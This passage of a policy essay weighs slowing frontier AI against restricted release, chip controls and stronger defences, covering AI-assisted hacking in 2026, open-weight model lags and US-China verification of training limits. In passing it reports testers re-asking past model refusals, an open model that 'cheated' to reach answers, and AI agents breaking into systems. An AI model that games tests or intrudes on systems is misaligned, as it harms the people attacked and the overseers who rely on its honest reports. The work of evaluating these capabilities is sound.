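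Cyberattacks are easier to carry out than biological attacks, but each usually does much less harm to people. Criminals who want a ransom need the victim to stay in business, which restrains them somewhat as trade restrains states. That restraint doesn't apply to terrorists, but they would find it hard to kill many people by hacking, because hospitals and power companies can often switch to manual methods and defenders can fix a weakness once they know about it. Still, after criminals attacked a London pathology company in 2024 and delayed blood tests, a hospital trust found that the delay had contributed to one patient's death. No terrorist group is publicly known to have killed anyone by hacking.

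AI could change that if it let a small group attack many hospitals or power stations at once, because there would be too few manual backups and repair crews for all of them. In the ShinyHunters cases, AI helped criminals reach many victims quickly, but they were copying data. Damaging physical equipment takes knowledge of particular machines, and the closest the criminals came to doing so was an unproven claim that they could control customers' electric-car chargers.

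### What terrorists have done with AI

Few terrorist uses of AI are publicly documented, and most of those are mundane. Supporters of Islamic State have used AI to produce propaganda videos. In May 2025 a man blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The FBI called it an act of terrorism, and investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The case shows that attackers turn to AI for information, but he might have succeeded without it, since people made car bombs long before chatbots existed.

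There is no public case of a terrorist group using AI to obtain a biological weapon. This is consistent with the trial's finding that mid-2025 models gave novices little help in the laboratory. But probably only a handful of groups have ever tried, which would also explain the absence of cases, so we can't infer from it how a determined group would do with a 2026 model. Some cases may also be missing from the public record, because developers can't see how people use open-weight models.

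## Whether misuse calls for slower development or other measures

If AI will soon give some terrorists or criminals a dangerous ability they would otherwise lack, slowing frontier development is one of at least four possible responses. Governments could also restrict who uses finished models, keep chips and model weights away from dangerous people, or strengthen defences so that an attack does less harm. Defences against biological attack include DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences, and disease surveillance to detect outbreaks early. The main defence against hackers is repairing software flaws.

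| Measure | What it blocks | Who bears the burden | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing the frontier | New abilities, for attackers and everyone else, until a later date | Everyone who would have gained from better models sooner | Developers elsewhere carry on, and published models stay in use |
| Restricting finished models | Attackers' use of the most capable models | Honest users whom the developer refuses | Attackers get past the filters, steal access or wait for another company's model |
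| Keeping chips and weights from dangerous actors | Theft of models, and large-scale training by attackers | Chip buyers, AI companies and their staff | Costs fall, or someone publishes an equivalent model |
| Strengthening defences | Harm from an attack, whatever tools the attacker used | Taxpayers, DNA companies and software maintainers | The work takes too long, or nobody pays for it |

Defences are worth having even if AI helps attackers very little, which is a considerable advantage while the evidence on how much it helps them is so uncertain. Disease surveillance also catches natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, and patched software also keeps out hackers who have no AI.

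### Keeping chips and weights from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes using the threat of sabotage to restrain governments. That threat would not deter a terrorist group. Against terrorists, the paper proposes nonproliferation, modeled on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Some proposals would regulate advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays to servers at known locations, and shut down if someone had moved it to a forbidden country.

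Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their model weights with background checks on staff and strict limits on who can reach the files. They want this security to stop terrorists and disloyal employees but not China's spies. They argue that keeping out a great power could take years and would mean removing the many Chinese researchers who work at American AI companies. For models on sale, they recommend filters and identity checks, so that a verified virologist could ask questions that an anonymous customer couldn't. Developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their AI to cause great harm.

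These precautions achieve little if another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing such weights may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival power, and they want an international agreement against releasing any model with the skills of an expert virologist. The parties would have to agree on how to measure those skills, and a high score on a virology test doesn't show that a model can help a novice in the laboratory.

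Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that terrorists could cause a catastrophe with future models. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she doubts that controls can keep such models away from terrorists for long. She says that reaching the frontier takes more computing power each year, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later, she says. Chip controls can affect who reaches the frontier, but a terrorist only needs a model with a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice engineer smallpox.

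She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would first watch enrichment plants and eventually anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even real nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that inspectors can control.

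Toner would use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, pay for drugs that work against many viruses, and help power and water companies improve their security. She would lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation could start sooner.

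The proposals from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Toner differ mainly over how long controls should last. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation is no permanent solution and say that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Toner welcomes short, targeted delays. She is more convincing about duration, because controls become more intrusive and less effective as they have to cover ever smaller computers. But her "couple of years" to prepare is the time until a model runs on a laptop. An attacker can rent a server, so the time to prepare ends when somebody publishes suitable weights, which may take only months.

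### One capability from closed model to open weights

The ability to find software flaws and turn them into working attacks went through most of this sequence in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a large advance in that ability, to selected partners that maintain important software. It committed $100 million in credits for their use of the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

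Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. OpenAI took about three. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. OpenAI also restricted its model's strongest security functions to vetted users, so defenders kept their head start. Without that restriction, Anthropic's caution would have given defenders only about three months.

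Open-weight models followed in June, when the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it was about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of open models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

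GLM-5.2 was still well short of Mythos Preview. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that GLM-5.2 beat Claude at detecting one common type of flaw, but that no open model came close to Mythos at producing working exploits. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, placed it significantly below the newest closed models. But it was the best open model so far, and The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not block offensive work.

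In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) describes outside tests in which Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, completed some multistage attacks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was out by September, so it probably matched the best closed models of March, just before Mythos Preview appeared. If the lag stayed the same, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive around the end of 2026. AISI warns that the past lag may not predict how soon open models match such a large jump.

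Nathan Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes "Black October", a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report* on open models, is reconsidering his own views, which makes his concern more persuasive. But a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw, so the number of disclosures doesn't show how many attacks occurred. Lambert himself takes reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

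### What defenders did with the head start

Organisations that could repair their own software made rapid progress. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so.

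Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed the numbers since. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 26,153 findings and 202 fixes by early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes by 2 November.

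Comparing the fixes with all the findings is too harsh, because nobody has checked most of the findings. Maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the roughly 5,100 flaws Anthropic had told them about. Only 15 of the fixes came after Garrity's September count. At that rate, maintainers would need about 50 years to fix the rest. The real rate is surely higher, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. The count must also omit some repairs by Anthropic's partners, because Firefox's 271 repairs alone exceed the total.

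The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the figures as early as June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that developers had patched almost nothing and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to check its claims. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, restricting Mythos gained defenders less time than Anthropic supposed, because attackers could find the same flaws with other models. His point is weaker for writing exploits, where the independent tests show a clear advance.

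The main shortage is of people to check reports and write repairs. By October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. False reports also take time that maintainers could have spent on real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and analysed 34. Of those, 19 described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as minor.

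Slowing frontier development would be a poor way to get more software flaws fixed. At the recent rate, six more months would produce about 45 fixes, but companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests repairs, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. Paying maintainers, or people to help them, would probably achieve more than extra time. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said it would shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the repairs installed.

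### How each measure changes the time for defence

A hypothetical timeline shows how the measures interact. Suppose that a closed model gains a dangerous ability in month 12, that an open-weight model matches it seven months later, and that the closed model's safeguards are too weak to stop attackers from misusing it if the public has access.

| Measure | Month defenders get the ability | Month attackers get it | Defenders' head start |
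|---|---|---|---|
| None: the closed model goes straight on sale | 12 | 12 | None |
| Restricted release | 12 | 19 | 7 months |
| Restricted release, and the leading company slows by six months alone | 18 | 19 | 1 month |
| Restricted release, and every developer slows by six months | 18 | 25 | 7 months |
| Restricted release, and developers of open models wait six extra months to publish | 12 | 25 | 13 months |

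Some defensive work needs the new model itself, such as searching for the flaws that the model could exploit. Defenders have the head start in the last column to do this. Other work can begin today, including DNA screening, stockpiling masks and training hospital staff to work without computers. The time available for that work depends on when attackers get the ability.

If only the leader slows down, attackers get the ability on the same date and defenders lose six months with the model. If the open developers copy the leader, its delay might also slow them by, say, three months. Attackers would then get the ability in month 22 instead of month 19, which gives defenders more time to stockpile masks. But defenders would have the model for only four months before attackers do, instead of seven, which gives them less time to find flaws with it. Delaying the release of open weights gives defenders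 more time for both, since they still get the closed model in month 12.

Chip controls have a similar effect to that delay if they make it harder for open-weight developers to catch up. Better defences don't change any of the dates, but they leave defenders with less work to do when attackers get the ability.

### When defences take longer than the head start

A head start of seven months is far too short for many defences. A fix protects users only once they install it, which can take longer than writing it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw that America's National Security Agency had been secretly exploiting. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's hacking tool in April. In May, two months after the fix was released, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Like that tool, a model's weights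 cannot be recalled once a developer has published them.

Defences against disease can take much longer. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and authorisation took until December. Scientists have sought a universal flu vaccine for decades. DNA screening is quicker to improve but still incomplete. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them. After a patch, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening helps only if DNA sellers use it, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

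New abilities may also arrive before defenders have dealt with the last ones. In tests that AISI published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network every time they completed a run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Users of an open model can do the same, so the result is a better guide to what a future open model could do.

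The test exaggerates the danger in other ways. The network had no human defenders and had not received security updates since before September. AISI had misconfigured a router, which gave the models an easier way in than intended. But GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an open model will match it between January and April 2027 if open models keep trailing by four to seven months. At that point, maintainers will probably still be working through the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

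The best reason to slow development for the sake of defence is that a lower pace can prevent a backlog of unprotected weaknesses from growing. Suppose a dangerous new ability appears every six months and a team needs 18 months to build defences against each one. Keeping up takes three teams. With only two, the backlog grows for as long as progress continues at that pace. If new abilities appeared every 12 months instead, two teams would be enough. A single delay would give defenders only a few extra months.

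Toner's case for adaptation has the same weakness. She admits that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI brings several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She doesn't recommend slowing frontier development, but slower progress is an obvious remedy if adaptation fails because progress is too fast. A slowdown would have to include the developers whose models attackers will use.

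### What delay withholds

Slowing the frontier delays defensive tools along with dangerous ones. Mozilla found its 271 Firefox vulnerabilities using Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had finished the model a year later, those flaws would have stayed in Firefox longer, and another company's model might have found them first. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the wider point that limiting which AI systems people develop and how far they spread also prevents beneficial uses, and that such limits become less practical as more developers appear.

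Restricted release withholds much less, but honest users outside the chosen group still lose something. A large bank can join a programme like Glasswing more easily than a small hospital can, so the hospital will be less prepared if attackers get hold of an equivalent model. Filters on biology questions hinder vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, although identity checks could restore most researchers' access.

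Most of the harm from a general slowdown would probably come from delaying medical advances. About 60 million people die each year. If, for illustration, a year's delay in AI postponed by a year medical advances that would prevent 1 per cent of these deaths, 600,000 more people would die. For comparison, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey initially put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. If such an outbreak killed 10 million people, that risk would amount to an average of 30,000 deaths a year, not all of them connected with AI. The outbreak would have to kill 200 million for the average to reach 600,000.

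These numbers are weak evidence either way, because nobody knows how many deaths AI will prevent. The loss from a slowdown would be smaller if promising drugs were already waiting for clinical trials, since finding more of them sooner would only lengthen the queue. Doctors could also still use existing models. Some forecasters put the risk much higher. Someone who expects AI to raise the chance of an outbreak that kills 20 million people to 5 per cent a year should expect an average of a million deaths a year from that source alone. But anyone who wants to slow all of AI because of bioterrorism needs either a much higher estimate of the risk than the median forecaster's or a low estimate of what AI can do for medicine.

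Developers can also hold back a dangerous ability without slowing everything else. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about hazardous biology from a model's training data. The resulting model had much less knowledge of the subject, and lengthy retraining failed to restore that knowledge. Filtering could therefore make open weights safer to publish, but it doesn't help if an attacker gives the model the missing texts as input. It also wouldn't work well for hacking, because finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing good software.

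### When slowing is the better remedy

Suppose each month of slowing delays attackers by *r* months, where *r* is between 0 and 1. Let *m* be the harm expected in each month when attackers have the ability and defences aren't ready, and *b* the benefits lost in each month of slowing. Leaving aside the risk that a rival gets ahead, slowing is better than doing nothing if

*r* × *m* > *b*.

If *m* is 10 and *b* is 4, slowing is worthwhile when *r* is above 0.4. If attackers rely on open models whose developers neither slow down nor copy the leader, *r* is 0, and the danger from misuse can't justify the leader's delay, however great that danger is. Some attackers do use American models, as the Yemeni missile cell did with Claude, and slowing would delay them. Restricting access deals with those attackers and sacrifices less than slowing development, provided the restrictions work.

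The formula also depends on defences eventually being ready, since otherwise slowing only postpones the harm. A government that slows AI because of bioterrorism but doesn't pay for DNA screening or disease surveillance therefore wastes most of the delay.

Slowing must also be better than more selective measures. Suppose developers of open models agreed to delay publication, and each month of delay held attackers back by a full month but reduced the benefit by only one unit. The net gain would be nine units a month. Slowing the whole frontier would gain at most six, even if every developer took part. Slowing would be the better choice only if the open developers refused to wait, or if attackers could easily steal closed models or get past their safeguards.

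For hacking, the evidence from 2026 favours restricted release and paid repair work over slowing development. Defenders need the newest models to find software flaws, and their progress depends mostly on how many people are available to fix them. That could change if models like GPT-6.2 Astra reach attackers while the backlog of unfixed flaws is still growing.

The argument for slowing AI is stronger for biological misuse because vaccines and disease surveillance take years to build, much of that work doesn't need a better model, and a single successful attack could kill far more people. But a rule against publishing the weights of models with expert-level virology skills would address that danger and hold back medicine much less than slowing all of AI. Either measure would fail if one capable country refused to adopt it.

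## Whether rival states could slow down together

A country that slows alone gives its rival time to catch up. If America and China slowed by the same amount, the gap between them would not have to change, and both would have more time to make their systems safe.

An agreement between rival states to slow AI development needs four things. Both governments must expect to be better off with it than without it. They must define the limit clearly enough that both know what counts as breaking it. Each must be able to detect cheating before the other gains much from it, and to respond in a way that removes the gain. In a trust dilemma, both governments want restraint, but each must also be confident that the other will hold back.

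### What each government says it fears

In September 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry and Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, both seemed to worry more about what rivals might do with AI than about how fast it was improving. Chen also wrote about threats to social stability. Xi came closer to voicing a fear of losing control of AI when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

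Trump's position is less clear. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" and said that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). But after the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). The two statements are consistent if he would accept similar rules in both countries but no international body to enforce them. American and Chinese inspectors could then still visit each other's data centres.

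| Fear | In Beijing | In Washington | What the two could agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Xi wants AI to stay under human control | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants human judgement "firmly in command" | Testing, incident reports, perhaps a limit on training |
| Attack by the other country | Chen fears foreign AI that finds flaws in Chinese infrastructure | Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous | A hotline, or rules for military AI |
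| Terrorists and criminals | Chen mentions "individuals with ulterior motives" | Trump says AI has "some bad elements" | Shared safeguards and warnings |
| Falling behind | Officials object to American chip controls | Bessent says "we must stay ahead" | Probably nothing |

Loss of control is the best reason for a joint limit on training, but both governments describe this fear more vaguely than any other. Bessent uses the fear of attack to argue for speed. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. His claim about Chinese models is false as stated, because Anthropic has reported hackers using Claude, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

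### Terrorism as a subject for agreement

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants ask whether their governments could work together against terrorists and criminals who use AI. Kyle Chan, whose essay the others answer, makes three proposals. The two countries could agree on which cyber, chemical and biological requests models should refuse, so that an attacker could not turn to the country with the laxer models. They could share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including the prompts they used. They could also set up a hotline in case a group attacked one country and made the other look responsible.

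Qi Haotian broadly agrees in his reply to Chan. He wants cooperation to begin with specific dangers, such as attacks on health networks or help with designing pathogens, and proceed in small steps that don't require agreement on political values. He also wants to protect poorer countries' access to AI and argues against "broad limitations on capability diffusion".

That last point could cause trouble for Chan's first proposal. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, so the proposal needs some limit on publishing the most dangerous ones, and that limit would mainly affect Chinese companies. A ban that covered only models with expert virology skills might be narrow enough for Qi to accept.

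Terrorism is still easier for the two countries to cooperate on than the pace of development. Neither falls behind in AI by refusing to help someone make a virus, and both are possible targets. They have also worked together against crime before, though Chan says only to a limited degree.

The United States and China don't always agree on who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that China blames for attacks, from one of its terrorism lists, saying there was no credible evidence that the group still existed. Neither government would want to share what it knows about hackers who work for it, and several of the most serious misuse cases Anthropic has disclosed involve people with links to states.

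An agreement on terrorism wouldn't slow development. It could slightly weaken the case for a joint slowdown, because there would be less harm from misuse for a slowdown to prevent. But it might also make a slowdown easier to negotiate, since officials who had exchanged warnings for a few years would know whom to contact about harder issues.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out how one government could check another's claims. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, but they are frank about the gaps in their methods. For a limit on training, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

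1. The governments agree on the largest amount of computation that anyone may use to train one model.
2. Each government declares its AI chips. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none leaves unnoticed.
3. Inspectors set aside the sites that could not carry out a large training run.
4. Every other site keeps a register of what its chips do, and inspectors check it.
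5. Inspectors add up the chip time that they can't explain. If it is too little for a forbidden run, the country has complied.

Tracking chips is easier than finding secret data centres, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips. The inspectors could check the register by repeating some of the declared work on computers that both countries trust. They could also attach a secure processor to each chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory, which they would compare with the register.

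Scher and Thiergart particularly favor a simpler method, limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. Answers to users' questions are small enough to pass through the slow connection, but training a large model would become inefficient because it requires thousands of chips to exchange huge updates.

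Power use is a weaker clue. At about 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws around 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But power use doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or running one, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a government trying to deceive inspectors could make either look like the other.

A strict limit on training runs is harder to check than a loose one because inspectors must account for more of a country's chip use. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 10²¹ a month. A run at the limit then takes about 100,000 chip-months, for instance 100,000 chips working for one month or 10,000 working for ten. A country with a million declared chips has 12 million chip-months a year. If inspectors can explain 99 per cent of them, the remaining 120,000 are enough for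 a forbidden run, though the cheat would have to combine many small amounts of chip time. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to explain about 99.2 per cent. If the limit were ten times as high, they would have to explain about 92 per cent.

### What could escape the inspectors

Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. In the example, twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could reach the limit in a month if the links between them didn't slow the work. Each site would use only about seven megawatts, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. Smuggled chips are another danger, since 10,000 undeclared chips could reach the limit in ten months.

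Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit on computation. If they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a training run at the limit in two years will match one that uses four times the limit today. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make compliance harder to check.

Companies can also improve a model after its first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. This consists largely of generating text, so limits on connections would hamper it less. Scher and Thiergart accept that governments may eventually need to monitor this later training and the use of finished models too. A cap on large training runs would also do little to prevent distillation or theft.

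China rents some of its AI computing power abroad, where outsiders could inspect it without entering China. HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that American chips will still provide about 65 per cent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, with nearly half of that share rented abroad. On those figures, close to a third of the total could be inspected this way. New American rules now require a licence for such rentals. If Washington refuses the licences, China will have less computing power for cheating on a slowdown agreement, but a larger share of what remains will be where foreigners cannot see it.

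Washington may build part of a verification system for its own purposes. HK01 reports that Amodei wants Congress to pass a bill requiring exported chips to confirm their location. Inspectors checking a joint slowdown could use the same feature, but Beijing is suspicious of it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips contained tracking or shutdown devices.

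Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, if they wanted to enough and let inspectors in. Cameras and inspectors already exist, but most of the more sophisticated methods still needed years of research when Scher and Thiergart wrote, although they thought one secure processor design could be ready to add to existing chips in under two years. I would rely more on the inspectors than on the devices, because governments that trusted each other too little to admit inspectors would probably also distrust the hardware.

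### How good detection has to be

Inspectors don't need to catch every cheat. In the safer version of the two-country game from earlier, racing alone is worth 80, joint slowing 60 and a joint race 42. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat early with probability *d*, after which both countries race. Cheating is then worth

80 × (1 − *d*) + 42 × *d*,

which is less than 60 once *d* exceeds about 0.53. In the trust dilemma, racing alone is worth only 50, so a country that understands the danger gains nothing by cheating even if nobody finds out. Inspections would then mainly reassure each government that the other sees the danger too.

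How quickly cheating is detected also matters. Suppose both countries promise to move at half speed while America is seven months ahead. If China secretly continues at full speed for six months, it gains three months and is still four behind. If America does the same, its lead grows to ten months, and China may be unable to recover the lost time. China therefore has more reason to insist on early detection, but it also has more reason to fear that inspectors will steal its secrets or find targets for sabotage.

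A country that catches another cheating can resume its own development, impose sanctions or threaten sabotage. Some proposals go further by giving each signatory a digital key to the others' data centres, so that any of them could stop everyone's AI work by withholding its key. No government is likely to accept that soon, because a rival that could stop a country's AI could also damage that country's economy.

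### What a limit is for and when it should end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how governments would know when to relax a limit. He assumes that the NATO countries and China cap the computation used for training, and that nobody can switch off anyone else's data centres. The cap would slow progress without stopping it, because algorithms and training data would keep improving. Signatories would then raise the cap in stages.

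The purpose of the limit determines when it should end. A government that fears losing control of AI could relax it when researchers can reliably align stronger models, while one that fears bioterrorism would wait for better defences. A government worried about unemployment might never want to relax it. Two countries that sign for different reasons could therefore both obey the limit and still disagree about when to lift it.

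Finke wants the condition for relaxing a limit to track the real danger, leave governments some freedom, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties, in that order of importance. These aims conflict. For example, a fixed date for relaxing the limit would be easy to verify but would not show whether relaxing it was safe.

| How the limit could end | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only when every signatory agrees | No country can end it early by itself | It may outlast the danger, so governments may refuse to sign |
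| On a fixed date, with a vote on renewal | Nobody can dispute the date | Companies can prepare to rush ahead and can lobby before the vote |
| By a country's withdrawal after giving notice | Governments sign more readily if they can leave | Other countries may reject the reasons given |
| When a council of experts judges that it is safe | The decision can follow progress in safety research | Governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts |

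He recommends a combined approach, in which a limit would last for a fixed first period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safe development. A country could leave early only in extraordinary circumstances. This approach would let governments act before scientists agree on what "safe" means, but it postpones the hardest argument, and the organisation might still have no good test when the period ended. Companies with billions at stake would also try to satisfy the wording of any test without removing the danger.

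Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawing from an agreement. He imagines a country outside it that obtains enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to leave and stay ahead. Four months is shorter than the notice period in nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements he uses for comparison. But America already has its data centres, so if it withdrew, it could start training the day it left, and China would have had only four months to prepare.

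### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Nuclear treaties show that enemies can agree to limit their most powerful weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Cuba in October 1962, set up a hotline the next year and signed their first limits on long-range missile launchers in May 1972. Richard Nixon signed them in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

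Those first limits covered things that satellites could count, such as missile silos. In the Brookings essays, Michael O'Hanlon argues that AI and biology will be harder to regulate because computers and laboratories lack such large, distinctive footprints. He is right about biology. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme that outsiders understood only after scientists defected. Frontier AI currently lies between missile silos and biology, since outsiders can easily see the largest data centres but not what happens inside them. If training spreads over many small sites, AI will become harder to monitor, as biology is.

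The comparison fails in other ways too. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other, so a few extra hidden missiles would have changed little, whereas a hidden training run might produce a model that speeds up the next one. The superpowers were also roughly equal, whereas China is behind in AI and would stay behind if both sides slowed equally. Unlike warheads, AI also has millions of paying customers, including businesses that depend on it.

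Governments also knew what nuclear weapons could do, because the weapons had already destroyed two cities. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war over Cuba at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that governments ready to negotiate an AI limit would fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war. That is reasonable for governments that have begun negotiating, but Trump has called the danger from AI a hoax.

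The nuclear treaties Finke studied offer little guidance on how to end a limit on AI. Neither they nor the environmental agreements in his survey specify when a treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. Their exit terms are mostly for countries that want to leave early. America used such terms to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice, and the United Nations still doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

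### The talks of 2026

Official talks between America and China on AI have so far dealt with communication and testing. Their officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements, neither of which mentions a limit on development.

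Four days later Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump said the companies would "self-police", according to the Associated Press. The accord's reported terms don't limit the pace of development, and no Chinese company signed it.

In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described what the next round of US-China talks might cover. The first task was to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second was to decide which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The third was to give more countries a voice, which would be hard to reconcile with Trump's dislike of "globalist regulation". The second task would be the most useful for a later slowdown, because it would give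 the governments practice in detecting and responding to breaches.

Bessent's aims were more modest. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips and rented computing power, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate.

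After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced an understanding on human control of military decisions. It had a partial precedent in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington hasn't said whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, and that the Chinese account of the meeting names no limits on military systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

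A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said that both countries had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade negotiators. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by 4 December, so it is unclear whether it took place. Three days before the planned date, Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

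### Distrust, money and the price of a deal

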